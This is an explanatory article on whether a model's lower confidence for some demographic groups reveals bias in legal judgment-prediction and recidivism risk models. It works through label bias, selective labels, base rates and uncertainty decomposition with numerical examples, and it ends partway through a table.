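# Using predictive uncertainty to detect demographic bias in legal outcome models

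## Legal outcome models and the idea that unequal confidence reveals bias

A legal outcome model is a statistical or AI model that predicts what a court will decide, or an event that matters to a court, such as whether a released defendant will be rearrested. Many of these models give a probability with each prediction, which indicates how certain the prediction is. Researchers have suggested that these probabilities could help detect discrimination. If a model's predictions are consistently less certain for women than for men, or for one ethnic group than for another, its training data may be biased.

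The idea that unequal confidence reveals bias applies to two different kinds of model, and "bias" can mean several different faults. Both facts limit what an auditor (here, anyone who checks a model for unfairness) can conclude from a difference in confidence.

### What the models take in and what they predict

One family of models predicts judgments from case text, usually a description of the facts. The training label, the answer the model learns to reproduce, is the court's ruling. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used 1,000 cases of the European Court of Human Rights, averaging roughly 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts each. The label was whether the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, gave 200 of these cases to two large language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and obtained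 a probability of violation from each.

Some courts produce more than two kinds of result. For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues collected 33,158 claims from judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The remaining 11.7% ended in another way, such as with an order to submit more evidence. The study's models received a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts.

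Those facts come from the judgment, which the judge wrote after deciding the case, and phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result. Watson and colleagues trained one model only on 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the outcome. It scored 56 on a scale where 100 is perfect and all three outcomes count equally. The same kind of model with the full text scored 62, and law PhD students with the same summaries scored about 51. A model's high confidence in such a case may therefore have little to do with the case's legal merits.

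The other family consists of risk scores, which courts, prisons and parole boards use to estimate what a person will do. They are based on a few facts from the person's record, such as age, charges and earlier convictions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, lists the predicted outcomes as rearrest, failure to appear in court and new conviction. It also reports that most tools in use appear to be classical statistical formulas, with little modern machine learning.

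The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use before trial, has nine factors, including earlier convictions, earlier sentences of incarceration and missed court dates. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, on the tool's own website, the scores estimate the likelihood of failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Officials then use a locally developed table to choose release conditions. The output is a score, not a probability. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) explains that the scores for failure to appear and new arrest run from 1 to 6. To measure the uncertainty in a failure-to-appear score of 4, an auditor has to find out how often people with that score missed court.

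Prisons in Catalonia have used a different tool, RisCanvi, since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) describes its 43 inputs, of which 20 are fixed, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 can change, such as level of education. RisCanvi uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Cut-offs then sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk. The label records whether the person received a new prison sentence and began to serve it within five years of release.

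### From a probability to a decision

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 24 and charged with burglary. He has two earlier convictions and once missed a court date. A risk score puts the probability of his rearrest within two years at 65%. The court's policy treats anyone at 50% or above as high risk, so Daniel gets that label and the judge keeps him in custody. If the cut-off were 70%, he would be labelled low risk.

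Raising the cut-off means that fewer people are wrongly flagged, but more people who go on to be rearrested are missed. The data do not determine where the cut-off should be, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as a normative matter.

A model's confidence is the higher of the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. For Daniel it is 65%. A defendant with a 35% probability of rearrest also gets a confidence of 65%, because the model assigns 65% to "no rearrest". Confidence alone therefore does not show whether a prediction helps or harms the person.

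Entropy turns the same information into a measure of uncertainty. For a prediction with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of one of them, the formula is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The result is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when the model is certain. Daniel's 65% gives 0.93, which is close to the value for a coin toss, while 90% gives 0.47. *Interpretable Active Learning* (Phillips, Chang and Friedler, 2017) notes that with two outcomes, searching for uncertain cases by low confidence, by a small margin between the answers or by high entropy finds the same cases. With three outcomes, as at the Employment Tribunal, these measures can lead to different cases.

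Other terms describe how predictions turn out across many people. Suppose the court releases 200 defendants and the police rearrest 80 of them. The base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome being predicted occurs, is 40%. The score had put 90 of the 200 defendants at high risk, and 55 of those 90 were rearrested.

- The false positive rate is the share of people without a rearrest whom the score wrongly put at high risk: 35 of 120, or 29%.
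- The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the score missed: 25 of 80, or 31%.

Base rates often differ between groups. In the 17,542 releases that Singh and Castillo studied, 50% of prisoners under 30 returned to prison, compared with 36% of those aged 30 or over. The rate was 42% for foreigners and 37% for Spanish nationals. Base rates can also be extreme. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in 89.8% of Saka's 1,000 cases, so a model that always predicted a violation would be right about 90% of the time.

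Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated score gives 100 defendants a 65% probability of rearrest, the police will rearrest about 65 of them. Saka points out that a confidence threshold can be taken literally only when the model is calibrated. On the 200 cases, the probabilities from Claude Opus 4.8 differed from the observed frequencies by 15.8 percentage points on average, and those from GPT-5.5 by 20.5 points. Saka chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations for that sample, so the errors could be larger or smaller on the Court's normal mix of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies of risk scores include calibration measures.

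A model can also be well calibrated but provide little information. One that gave every released prisoner in Catalonia a 39% chance of return would match the overall frequency in Singh and Castillo's data but would not distinguish one prisoner from another.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The uncertainty behind Daniel's 65% might come from the world or from the model. Two men with the same record as Daniel can have different outcomes because one finds steady work and the other does not. If their files contain nothing about work, training the model on thousands more files of the same kind will not help it tell them apart. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, describe it as irreducible noise in the data, but it is irreducible only given the facts on file. A court might reduce it by starting to record employment.

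Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's limited knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. The Catalan data include 655 releases of women, under 4% of the total. A model therefore has few examples of how a woman's record relates to whether she returns to prison, so a different sample of women might have led to different predictions.

A single probability does not show how much of each kind of uncertainty it contains. Researchers usually separate them by comparing the predictions of several versions of a model. For risk scores, the aleatoric part is probably large. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that measured how often a tool ranks a person who has the outcome above a person who does not. The results ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. More elaborate methods have brought mixed gains over simple formulas, which suggests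 that the recorded facts contain little additional predictive information.

### Four things that people call bias

A model may make one kind of mistake more often for one group. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial US risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the news organisation ProPublica found a false positive rate of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. An auditor has to decide which errors to compare, because when base rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot have equal false positive and false negative rates across them and also be right equally often about the people it labels high risk.

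Testing for unequal treatment of like cases means comparing people whose cases are the same in every respect that ought to matter. Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, examined narcotics and theft cases from Cook County, Illinois. Among men, 62% of Black defendants and 64% of white defendants were released without having to pay. Among women, the figures were 49% and 53%. These raw shares do not establish unequal treatment, because the groups may differ in their charges or records. An auditor has to compare defendants who match on both.

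**Faulty data.** The records may be incomplete or wrong. One group may have too few cases, as women do in Catalonia. The recorded outcome may also be a poor stand-in for the event of interest. This problem is serious for risk scores because a rearrest only approximates a new offence, whereas a judgment model predicts the ruling itself. If the police patrol Daniel's street more heavily than others, he is more likely to be arrested for the same conduct. Singh and Castillo object to rearrest labels because arrest rates often differ between demographic groups and because a court has not scrutinised the arrest. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that parole and probation conditions affect rearrest more directly than they affect reoffending.

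Systematic error of this sort is called label bias when it affects one group more than another. The court's decisions create a related problem, which researchers call selective labels. Nobody can observe whether Daniel would have been rearrested if the judge had released him, so his record has no outcome.

A dataset may accurately record an unjust court decision. For example, a rule that only defendants with a fixed address can get bail keeps homeless people in jail even when courts apply it consistently, and a dataset of the resulting decisions contains no mistake to correct. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) uses the term "historical bias" for inherited patterns of discrimination, and notes that they can persist even with sound sampling and an accurate system. Precedent carries such patterns into later legal text. *Pile of Law* (2022), which documents a large collection of legal texts, warns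 that some of its court opinions may rely on older cases from legal regimes that discriminated by race.

The last two faults need different remedies. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that cleaning the data or improving the method can often reduce collection errors. When the data accurately reflect past discrimination, the remedy may be structural and politically contested.

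### The proposal in BayesJudge

In *BayesJudge*, Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of unequal confidence to legal prediction. BayesJudge adds uncertainty estimates to BERT-type language models, which are small by 2026 standards. In the introduction, they suggest that if a model is regularly very unsure about cases from particular demographic groups, this "could flag potential bias" and would prompt an investigation into the model's training data and algorithms.

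This modest claim makes high uncertainty a reason to look further, but does not specify which kind of bias an investigation would find. It is only a motivating example, and the paper does not test it. The experiments use one dataset of about 11,500 European Court of Human Rights cases, labelled as violation or no violation, and another of 2,400 statements from US legal texts, where the task is to recognise which statements overrule an earlier decision. Azam and colleagues report accuracy and related scores for each dataset as a whole, with no breakdown by gender, race or any other demographic group. The paper therefore offers no evidence on whether high uncertainty accompanies bias.

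Azam and colleagues evaluated BayesJudge with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. With the full set of human rights cases, the method improved the scores of four language models by 0.001 to 0.004. Some models gained more when training examples were scarce. With 15 examples, Legal-BERT's score improved from 0.215 to 0.200. Azam and colleagues also acknowledge that BayesJudge tends to become overconfident as the amount of data grows, even when its predictions are wrong. An auditor who looks for uncertain predictions could therefore miss a group for which the model makes many confident mistakes.

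Performance also depended on wording. When Azam and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase the overruling statements in the test set into simpler language, Legal-BERT's F1 score, a measure of correct classification with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.979 to 0.911. They then had ChatGPT put passages that a model was unsure about into more technical legal terms, which raised accuracy on those passages by 20% to 27%. If one group's cases are more often written in plain language, perhaps because fewer of its members have lawyers, a model might be less sure about those cases for this reason alone.

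### Where the idea came from and why it attracts auditors

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) linked uncertainty to discrimination before BayesJudge did. Their paper, *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, introduced the term "uncertainty bias" for harm that uncertainty itself can cause. They simulated a lender whose white and non-white applicants all had a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approved a loan only if the lower end of the model's 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values around its estimate, was above 90%. When non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, their interval was so wide that none received a loan.

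The labels in this simulation contained no error and the groups were equally reliable. The only difference was that one group had fewer cases. Uncertainty led to unfair decisions because the lender's rule penalised it, which is different from uncertainty revealing a fault in the recorded outcomes. The following year, Phillips and colleagues developed a way to measure uncertainty bias and applied it to recidivism data. Kuzucu and colleagues later proposed defining a model as fair if its uncertainty is the same for every group.

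Much of the appeal of uncertainty is that an auditor can often calculate it as soon as the model makes its predictions, given the model's output and each person's demographic group. To calculate a false positive rate, the auditor has to know who went on to reoffend. With RisCanvi's five-year label, the outcomes for people released in 2019 were complete only in 2024, and the auditor never observes an outcome for defendants who stay in custody. Kuzucu and colleagues recommend their measure as a diagnostic tool when clean and accurate labels are not readily available. They present the link to biased labels as a hypothesis and leave tests with unbiased labels to future experiments.

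Their own artificial datasets give reason for caution about using uncertainty in place of error rates. In one, a model was 95% accurate for both groups, yet its aleatoric uncertainty was more than four times as high for one of them. In another, uncertainty was almost equal across the groups, but the false positive rate was 38% for one and 4% for the other. An auditor who looked only at uncertainty would have flagged the model in the first case and missed the gap in false positive rates in the second.

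The method can calculate uncertainty without outcome data, but it still needs that data to check calibration. If a model overstates its confidence for only one group, comparing the two groups' uncertainty will be misleading, and researchers can detect the error only with a record of what happened to the people in each group.

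## What each kind of data bias does to a model's confidence

Too few cases, random recording errors and missing facts usually make a model less certain about the group they affect. Recording errors that consistently go in one direction, selective records and discriminatory rulings can lower its certainty, raise it or leave it unchanged. An auditor can therefore use low confidence to find some of these faults, but not all of them.

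A simple model shows why. Two groups of released defendants, A and B, each have a true reoffending rate of 40%. The model's only input is a person's group, so it predicts each person's risk as the reoffending rate in that group's records. If that rate is p, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p). Variance and entropy are both highest when p is 50%. With accurate records and plenty of cases, both groups have a variance of 0.24 and an entropy of 0.971 bits, so there is no confidence gap.

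### Too few cases

A rate calculated from a sample has a standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. For a true rate p and n cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true rate is 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 7 points with 50, so an auditor with 50 cases could easily get about 33% or 47%.

The shortage gets worse when the model uses facts about individuals. Three yes-or-no facts, such as an earlier conviction, a missed court date and a current job, divide people into eight types. If the types are equally common, the larger sample has 125 cases of each and the smaller one about six, so the standard errors rise to about 4 and 20 points.

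When a model has too few cases from a group, the resulting uncertainty is epistemic, and four times as many cases would halve the standard error. Even careful data collection can leave such a shortage. Goodman and Flaxman point out that a random sample includes a minority only in proportion to its size, and that public health researchers sometimes oversample minorities for this reason.

A single probability may not reveal the shortage. A model that copies the rate from 50 cases will give a probability near 40%, just as it would with 1,000. The variance calculated from the smaller sample is slightly lower on average, at 0.235. The shortage becomes visible when a method considers a range of plausible rates. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) illustrates this with a Bayesian model, which keeps a range of plausible probabilities for each person and averages over it. The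 averages can be close to 0% or 100% in the larger group, where the ranges are narrow, but the wide ranges in the smaller group pull its averages towards the middle.

Scarce data does not explain every difference in uncertainty between groups. Phillips and colleagues started with a small set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, then added 2,000 more, selected because the model was uncertain about them. This removed most of the difference in uncertainty between white and Hispanic people, but the model remained considerably more uncertain about Black people.

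### Random recording errors

Suppose clerks enter the wrong outcome in a share e of group B's files, at the same rate for people who reoffended and people who didn't. If the true reoffending rate is p, the recorded rate becomes p + e(1 − 2p). As long as clerks get most files right, this moves every probability towards 50%. With errors in 10% of files, a 40% rate becomes 42%, and the model's confidence falls from 60% to 58%. For people with a 10% risk, the recorded rate becomes 18%, and confidence falls from 90% to 82%.

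Worse records lead to lower confidence, which is the pattern an auditor would hope for. But the effect is tiny in the middle of the scale. If clerks got one file in ten wrong, confidence would drop by only two points.

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) show that linear regression still recovers the right relationship when errors are unrelated to both the inputs and the true outcome. Yes-or-no records cannot meet that condition, because a mistake always turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes. Predicted probabilities therefore shrink towards 50%. If the error rate is the same for everyone, the ranking does not change, so a person with a 60% risk still ranks above one with a 20% risk.

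### Missing facts

Now suppose that half of each group has steady work and a 20% risk of reoffending, while the other half has no work and a 60% risk. The overall rate is still 40%. If group A's files record employment, the model can give each half its own risk. The average variance is then 0.20 and the average confidence is 70%. If group B's files do not record employment, the model gives everyone in group B a 40% risk, with a variance of 0.24 and a confidence of 60%.

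Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate this problem from scarcity. They divide a model's expected error for each group into three parts:

- **Noise** is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded facts.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error that remains because the type of model does not suit the group, for instance when a straight line approximates a curve.
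- **Variance** here means the effect of instability, because a different training sample would have produced different predictions.

Adding cases makes a model's predictions more stable, but reducing noise requires more facts about each case. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors for both only if it has more information or performs worse than the best possible model.

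As a dataset grows, a model's error roughly follows the curve αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of cases and α, β and δ are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as cases are added, but δ stays the same. If two groups have different values of δ, more cases will not make their errors equal.

*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) finds that leaving sensitive facts such as group membership out of a model generally does not remove unequal effects, and can worsen them by making predictions less certain. In lending, people from groups with lower average repayment are often more likely to be wrongly refused a loan, and less precise predictions tend to widen that gap.

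Chen and colleagues put historical bias in the labels outside the scope of their study. Their method treats the recorded outcome as correct, so a model could have low noise and still predict the wrong thing.

### Label bias in one direction

Suppose group B's records list every real reoffender but also wrongly list a share b of the people who did not reoffend. Non-reoffenders make up 60% of the group, so the recorded reoffending rate is 0.4 + 0.6b. Group A's records remain accurate.

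| Share of true negatives recorded as positive (b) | Recorded rate in group B | Variance | Entropy | Model's certainty about B, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.240 | 0.971 | Same |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.248 | 0.995 | Lower |
| 1/6 | 50% | 0.250 | 1.000 | Lower (largest gap) |
| 1/3 | 60% | 0.240 | 0.971 | Same |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.210 | 0.881 | Higher |

The check works at first, because when a tenth of the true negatives are mislabelled, the model is less certain about group B, and an auditor would rightly investigate that group's records. The gap in certainty between the groups is largest when one sixth are mislabelled and shrinks as that share rises further.

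When one third of group B's true negatives are mislabeled, the gap in confidence between the groups disappears. A fifth of all group B's labels are then wrong, and the model predicts reoffending for everyone in the group, yet its confidence is 60% for both groups. When half of the true negatives are mislabeled, the gap reverses, and the model is less certain about group A. An auditor who treats uncertainty as a sign of bad data will then suspect the group whose records are accurate.

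The gap vanishes when the recorded rate reaches 1 − p, where p is the true rate. This happens when the fraction of true negatives falsely recorded as positive, b, equals (1 − 2p)/(1 − p). For a true rate of 20%, that fraction is 75%. If the true rate is 50% or more, any false positives in the records reduce uncertainty.

The direction of the error also matters. If a group's true reoffending rate is 40% but the records omit a quarter of its reoffenders, the recorded rate is 30% and the variance is 0.21, the same as in the bottom row of the table, where the error exaggerates the group's risk.

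A model that uses individual facts has the same problem. In the group with employment on file, the half with jobs have a 20% risk of reoffending and the half without have a 60% risk. If the records wrongly list half of the people who did not reoffend as reoffenders, the recorded risks become 60% and 80%. The model's confidence falls from 80% to 60% for people with jobs and rises from 60% to 80% for people without them, so the average stays at 70%.

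Missing positive cases can even raise a model's confidence. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives an example in which a disadvantaged group is split evenly between two regions of the data. Positive cases, such as qualified job applicants, make up two thirds of the people in the first region and one third in the second. Two thirds of the group's positive cases then go missing from the training data. Unqualified people now outnumber qualified ones by three to two even in the first region, so the model with the fewest errors on these data rejects the entire group, including every qualified member. These figures imply that the model's average confidence would rise from 67% to 73%.

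An experiment on medical-style image analysis would be a poor guide to courts, but a similar rise and fall appears with label errors in other kinds of data.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports an audit of models that outline regions in images, trained with biased labels for one group. The measured error rate was 2.1% with no biased labels, 7.6% when half of the group's labels were biased, and 3.1% when all of them were. The rate probably fell because a model can learn a consistent error more easily than a mixture of right and wrong labels. The audit did not measure the models' uncertainty.

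More data make the model more confident in the same wrong rate. With 50 cases and b at one third, group B's recorded rate is 60%, give or take 7 points. With 1,000 cases it is still 60%, which is 20 points too high, but the margin narrows to 1.5 points. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) found in experiments that collecting more data can make bias worse when researchers overlook errors in the labels. They also found that performance gaps sometimes pointed to the wrong group as disadvantaged. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that measures of epistemic uncertainty leave out systematic error, so these measures offer little protection.

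Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in how often the recorded label matches the outcome of interest. They stress that nobody can establish this from the data alone, because it depends on what the model is supposed to predict. Their formula does not account for the direction of the errors. If 10% of labels are wrong in both groups, but the errors exaggerate risk in one and understate it in the other, the formula shows no label bias. With a true rate of 40% in both groups, the recorded rates would be 50% and 30%.

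The data faults that lower a model's confidence are not necessarily the most harmful. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data of seven datasets, including COMPAS. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's cases, or changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the models on data without these changes. Removing cases led to less discrimination than the literature usually suggests. Label bias mattered more, especially when other facts in the data revealed group membership. The study did not measure confidence, but its results and the calculations above together suggest that an auditor who relies on confidence may detect missing cases and overlook label bias, which can do more harm.

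### Arrest as a proxy for offending

The concern with risk scores is that they use rearrest to measure reoffending. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) gives differences in involvement in crime and differences in law enforcement as two possible causes of racial differences in rearrest. Rearrest data alone can't distinguish between these causes, so the paper examines how fairness findings change under different assumptions about the hidden label errors.

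In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) model the effect of heavier policing in some neighbourhoods. They cite research from Seattle, where concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are also less likely to offend in future, but may be more likely to be rearrested. Adding neighbourhood to a risk score then improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of offending. An auditor who sees the score's uncertainty fall could wrongly conclude that it now predicts offending better.

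*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) tries to correct for unequal enforcement. It starts with people who have arrest records in Harris County, Texas, and uses national surveys to estimate how often an offence leads to an arrest in each population group. Dividing arrests by that rate gives an estimate of offences. For example, two arrests imply 20 offences if one offence in ten leads to an arrest, but 10 if one in five does. Comparing people with equal arrest records can therefore make a risk score seem less biased than it is.

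The size of the problem depends on the crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police often seek out themselves. For violent crime, the racial makeup of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that in arrest data. This is somewhat reassuring about overall numbers, but it does not establish that rearrest reliably measures reoffending by individuals.

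Unequal enforcement can make a model less certain about the group whose records are more complete. Suppose 40% of people in both groups reoffend, and police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and three quarters in group B. The rearrest rates are 20% and 30%, with variances of 0.16 and 0.21, so the model is less certain about group B even though its records miss fewer offences. If 80% of both groups reoffend, the same policing produces rearrest rates of 40% and 60%. The variances are then equal, so the confidence gap disappears, but the difference in predicted risk doubles to 20 points.

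*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* concludes that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, and attributes the bias to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Likewise, a model's high confidence that someone will be rearrested may be justified, but it does not justify the same confidence that the person will reoffend.

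### Correct labels and different base rates

A difference in base rates alone can also produce a confidence gap, even when the data record every case correctly. If 20% of one group and 40% of another reoffend, the variances are 0.16 and 0.24, and the model's confidence is 80% for the first group and 60% for the second.

The COMPAS data show the effect on a smaller scale. In the version that Ceccon and colleagues used, 61% of white people and 48% of Black people had no recorded reoffence. A model given only a person's race would have an entropy of 0.965 for white people and 0.998 for Black people. Unequal policing may have affected those rates, but the same rates would produce the same gap in entropy even if they were perfectly accurate. Base rates may also partly explain why extra cases did not remove the uncertainty about Black people in Broward County.

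Groups with very different base rates can have the same predictive uncertainty. For example, rates of 30% and 70% both give a variance of 0.21 and a confidence of 70%.

The data alone may not show whether a difference in rates between groups is real. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) studied algorithms that flag unusual cases. In one experiment, the researchers removed some of one group's true outliers, which lowered its recorded base rate. In another, they gave the groups different base rates from the start. The unfair results were similar in both. An auditor who finds a confidence gap therefore needs outside evidence about the true rates, such as surveys of victims, before concluding that the labels are wrong.

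### Selective labels

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that when decisions about whose outcomes enter the data discriminate against a group, a model trained on that data can learn to favor that group.

The main example is police searches. Officers search people they think are likely to carry contraband, and a model learns only from those searches. Officers can see suspicious behaviour, but the database does not record it.

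Suppose that half of all pedestrians behave suspiciously and have a 60% chance of carrying contraband, while the rest have a 20% chance. These figures are the same for Black and white people. Officers search white pedestrians only if they behave suspiciously, so they find contraband in 60% of those searches. Out of prejudice, they search every Black pedestrian and find contraband in 40% of those searches. A model trained on these searches estimates the risk at 60% for white people and 40% for Black people. Police discrimination has made the model more favourable to Black people than to white people. The variance of the predicted outcome is 0.24 for both groups, so a comparison of uncertainty would not reveal the discrimination.

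Rambachan and Roth prove a general version. In their model, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband and loses c for each search. A prejudiced officer gains an extra τ from searching a Black person, so searches when the probability of contraband is at least c − τ. As τ grows, officers search more Black people who show few signs of carrying anything. The trained model's predicted risk for Black people then falls or stays the same. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

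The result depends on several conditions. Officers must act on information that the database lacks, and their prejudice must work like a lower threshold for searching Black people. The outcome must be recorded without bias, which excludes cases where officers plant or ignore evidence. The model's data must also include a person's race or other facts from which the model can infer it. Otherwise the average predictions for the two groups can move the other way.

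Bias reversal can occur without extra records about the disadvantaged group. Rambachan and Roth extend the result to hiring, where a prejudiced manager hires fewer Black applicants but chooses those with unusually strong qualities that are not in the data. Bail is similar. Suppose a judge releases everyone in group A but uses something not on file to release only the half of group B with a 20% risk of rearrest. The recorded rearrest rate is 40% for group A and 20% for group B, so the model's confidence is 60% for group A and 80% for group B.

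This confidence is misplaced for the people the judge detained, whose true risk is 60%. Epistemic uncertainty is higher for group B because fewer of its members were released, but the difference is too small to serve as a warning. If each group has 1,000 defendants, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points for group B and 1.5 for group A. The detained defendants, whose outcomes are missing, differ from the released ones, and the released group's records don't show by how much.

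The choice of label can reverse the result again. If a model predicts whether officers will search someone, it reproduces their prejudice, and its predictions for Black people become less favourable as τ grows. The same happens if researchers assume that everyone officers did not search was carrying nothing.

Rambachan and Roth tested all three versions on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They created training sets with different levels of bias by treating some searches as if they had never happened. As the simulated officers became more biased, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two versions placed more.

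### Discriminatory decisions that the records report correctly

Rambachan and Roth's result implies that models that predict judgments inherit prejudice, because their label is the decision itself. If a judge refuses every applicant from one country, the entropy of those decisions is zero. A fairer judge, who grants some of those claims after considering the evidence, is harder to predict.

Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017), in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, studied this in about 602,500 US asylum records, of which 35% ended in a grant. A model given only the judge's identity predicted 71% of outcomes correctly, compared with 65% for always predicting a refusal. Adding the applicant's nationality raised accuracy to 76%, and using all the facts available when a case opened raised it to 82%. Dunn and colleagues note that a judge who always or never grants asylum is necessarily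 predictable. They also found that highly predictable judges held fewer hearings on average, which may mean that these judges decided before considering the details.

The grant rate was 53% for applicants from China and 8.7% for those from El Salvador. A model given only nationality would predict a grant for a Chinese applicant with 53% confidence and a denial for a Salvadoran applicant with 91% confidence. The low Salvadoran rate could reflect weaker claims, prejudice or both, and the model's confidence would be the same in each case.

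Discrimination lowers a model's confidence when only some judges discriminate and the model's inputs don't identify the judge. Suppose every judge grants strong claims from group A, but some judges refuse all claims from group B. If 10% of judges do this, the model is 90% confident that a strong claim from group B will succeed. If half do, its confidence falls to 50%, and a comparison with group A would expose the problem. If 90% do, the model is 90% confident that the claim will fail. If all do, the model is as confident about strong claims from group B as about those from group A, so the comparison no longer shows a gap.

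Differences between courts have a similar effect. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) describes earlier findings that the immigration court in Orlando granted 76% of Chinese applicants' claims, while the court in Atlanta granted 7%. A model given the court's name would be 76% confident of a grant in Orlando and 93% confident of a refusal in Atlanta. If the courts heard equal numbers of cases, a model without the court's name would be about 58% confident of a refusal in both. Adding the name would make the predictions more certain, but it would not make the treatment of applicants more equal.

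Judges' personal patterns can be consistent enough for a model to learn. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained models on 18,937 French appeal court rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The best models trained on a single judge's decisions reached an F1 score of 92.85%. A model trained on many judges' decisions reached 82.63%, despite having 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not transfer well to other judges. A model trained without the judge's identity would treat some of these stable habits as random variation between cases.

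Predictable decisions are not proof of discrimination either. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025), in *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical*, examined more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions and found judges who had issued only refusals in the sample. They argue that a model can predict accurately from facts with no legal relevance, such as the judge's identity, even if the decisions are fair. Judges may specialise in certain kinds of claim, and the published cases may not represent all of a judge's work. Nationality, religion and political opinion are among the legal grounds for protection, so grant rates can differ between groups even when judges apply the law correctly. An auditor would have to read the claims and the reasons for refusing them to find out whether a judge who always refuses is prejudiced.

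## Obtaining an uncertainty estimate

An auditor can measure a model's uncertainty in several ways, which can produce very different estimates for the same person. The simplest is to use the probability the model already outputs. Other methods compare predictions from several versions of the model, or use past cases with known outcomes to identify a set of plausible predictions for a new case. These methods need more data, more computing or more access to the model.

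### The model's own probability

If a model outputs probabilities, an auditor can calculate confidence or entropy from them alone. If a tool outputs only a label, such as "high risk", the auditor can't tell from the label how uncertain the prediction is. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, point out that arrest probabilities of 90% and 51% lead to the same forecast, although the forecast is much less reliable at 51%.

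The reported probability may also be inaccurate. Kuzucu and colleagues found that a neural network's confidence on the COMPAS data did not match its accuracy.

A single probability also does not show how stable the prediction is. Daniel's 65% might have been 50% or 80% if a few people in the training data had been replaced with others. To find out, an auditor needs more than one prediction for him.

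### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Imagine one with three members, which put Daniel's risk of rearrest at 50%, 65% and 80%. Kuzucu and colleagues use a formula that splits the variance of such predictions into two parts. With two possible outcomes and M members, where pₘ is one member's probability and p̄ is the average, it becomes:

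Aleatoric part = (1/M) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ)

Epistemic part = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty within each member's prediction. For Daniel it is (0.25 + 0.2275 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.2125. The epistemic part is the disagreement between members, measured as the average squared distance from their mean prediction, p̄ = 65%. For Daniel it is (0.0225 + 0 + 0.0225) / 3 = 0.015. The two parts add up to 0.2275, which equals p̄(1 − p̄), the variance an auditor would calculate from the mean alone.

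Very different ensembles can therefore have the same total:

| Predictions of the three members | Average | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 65%, 65% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.2275 |
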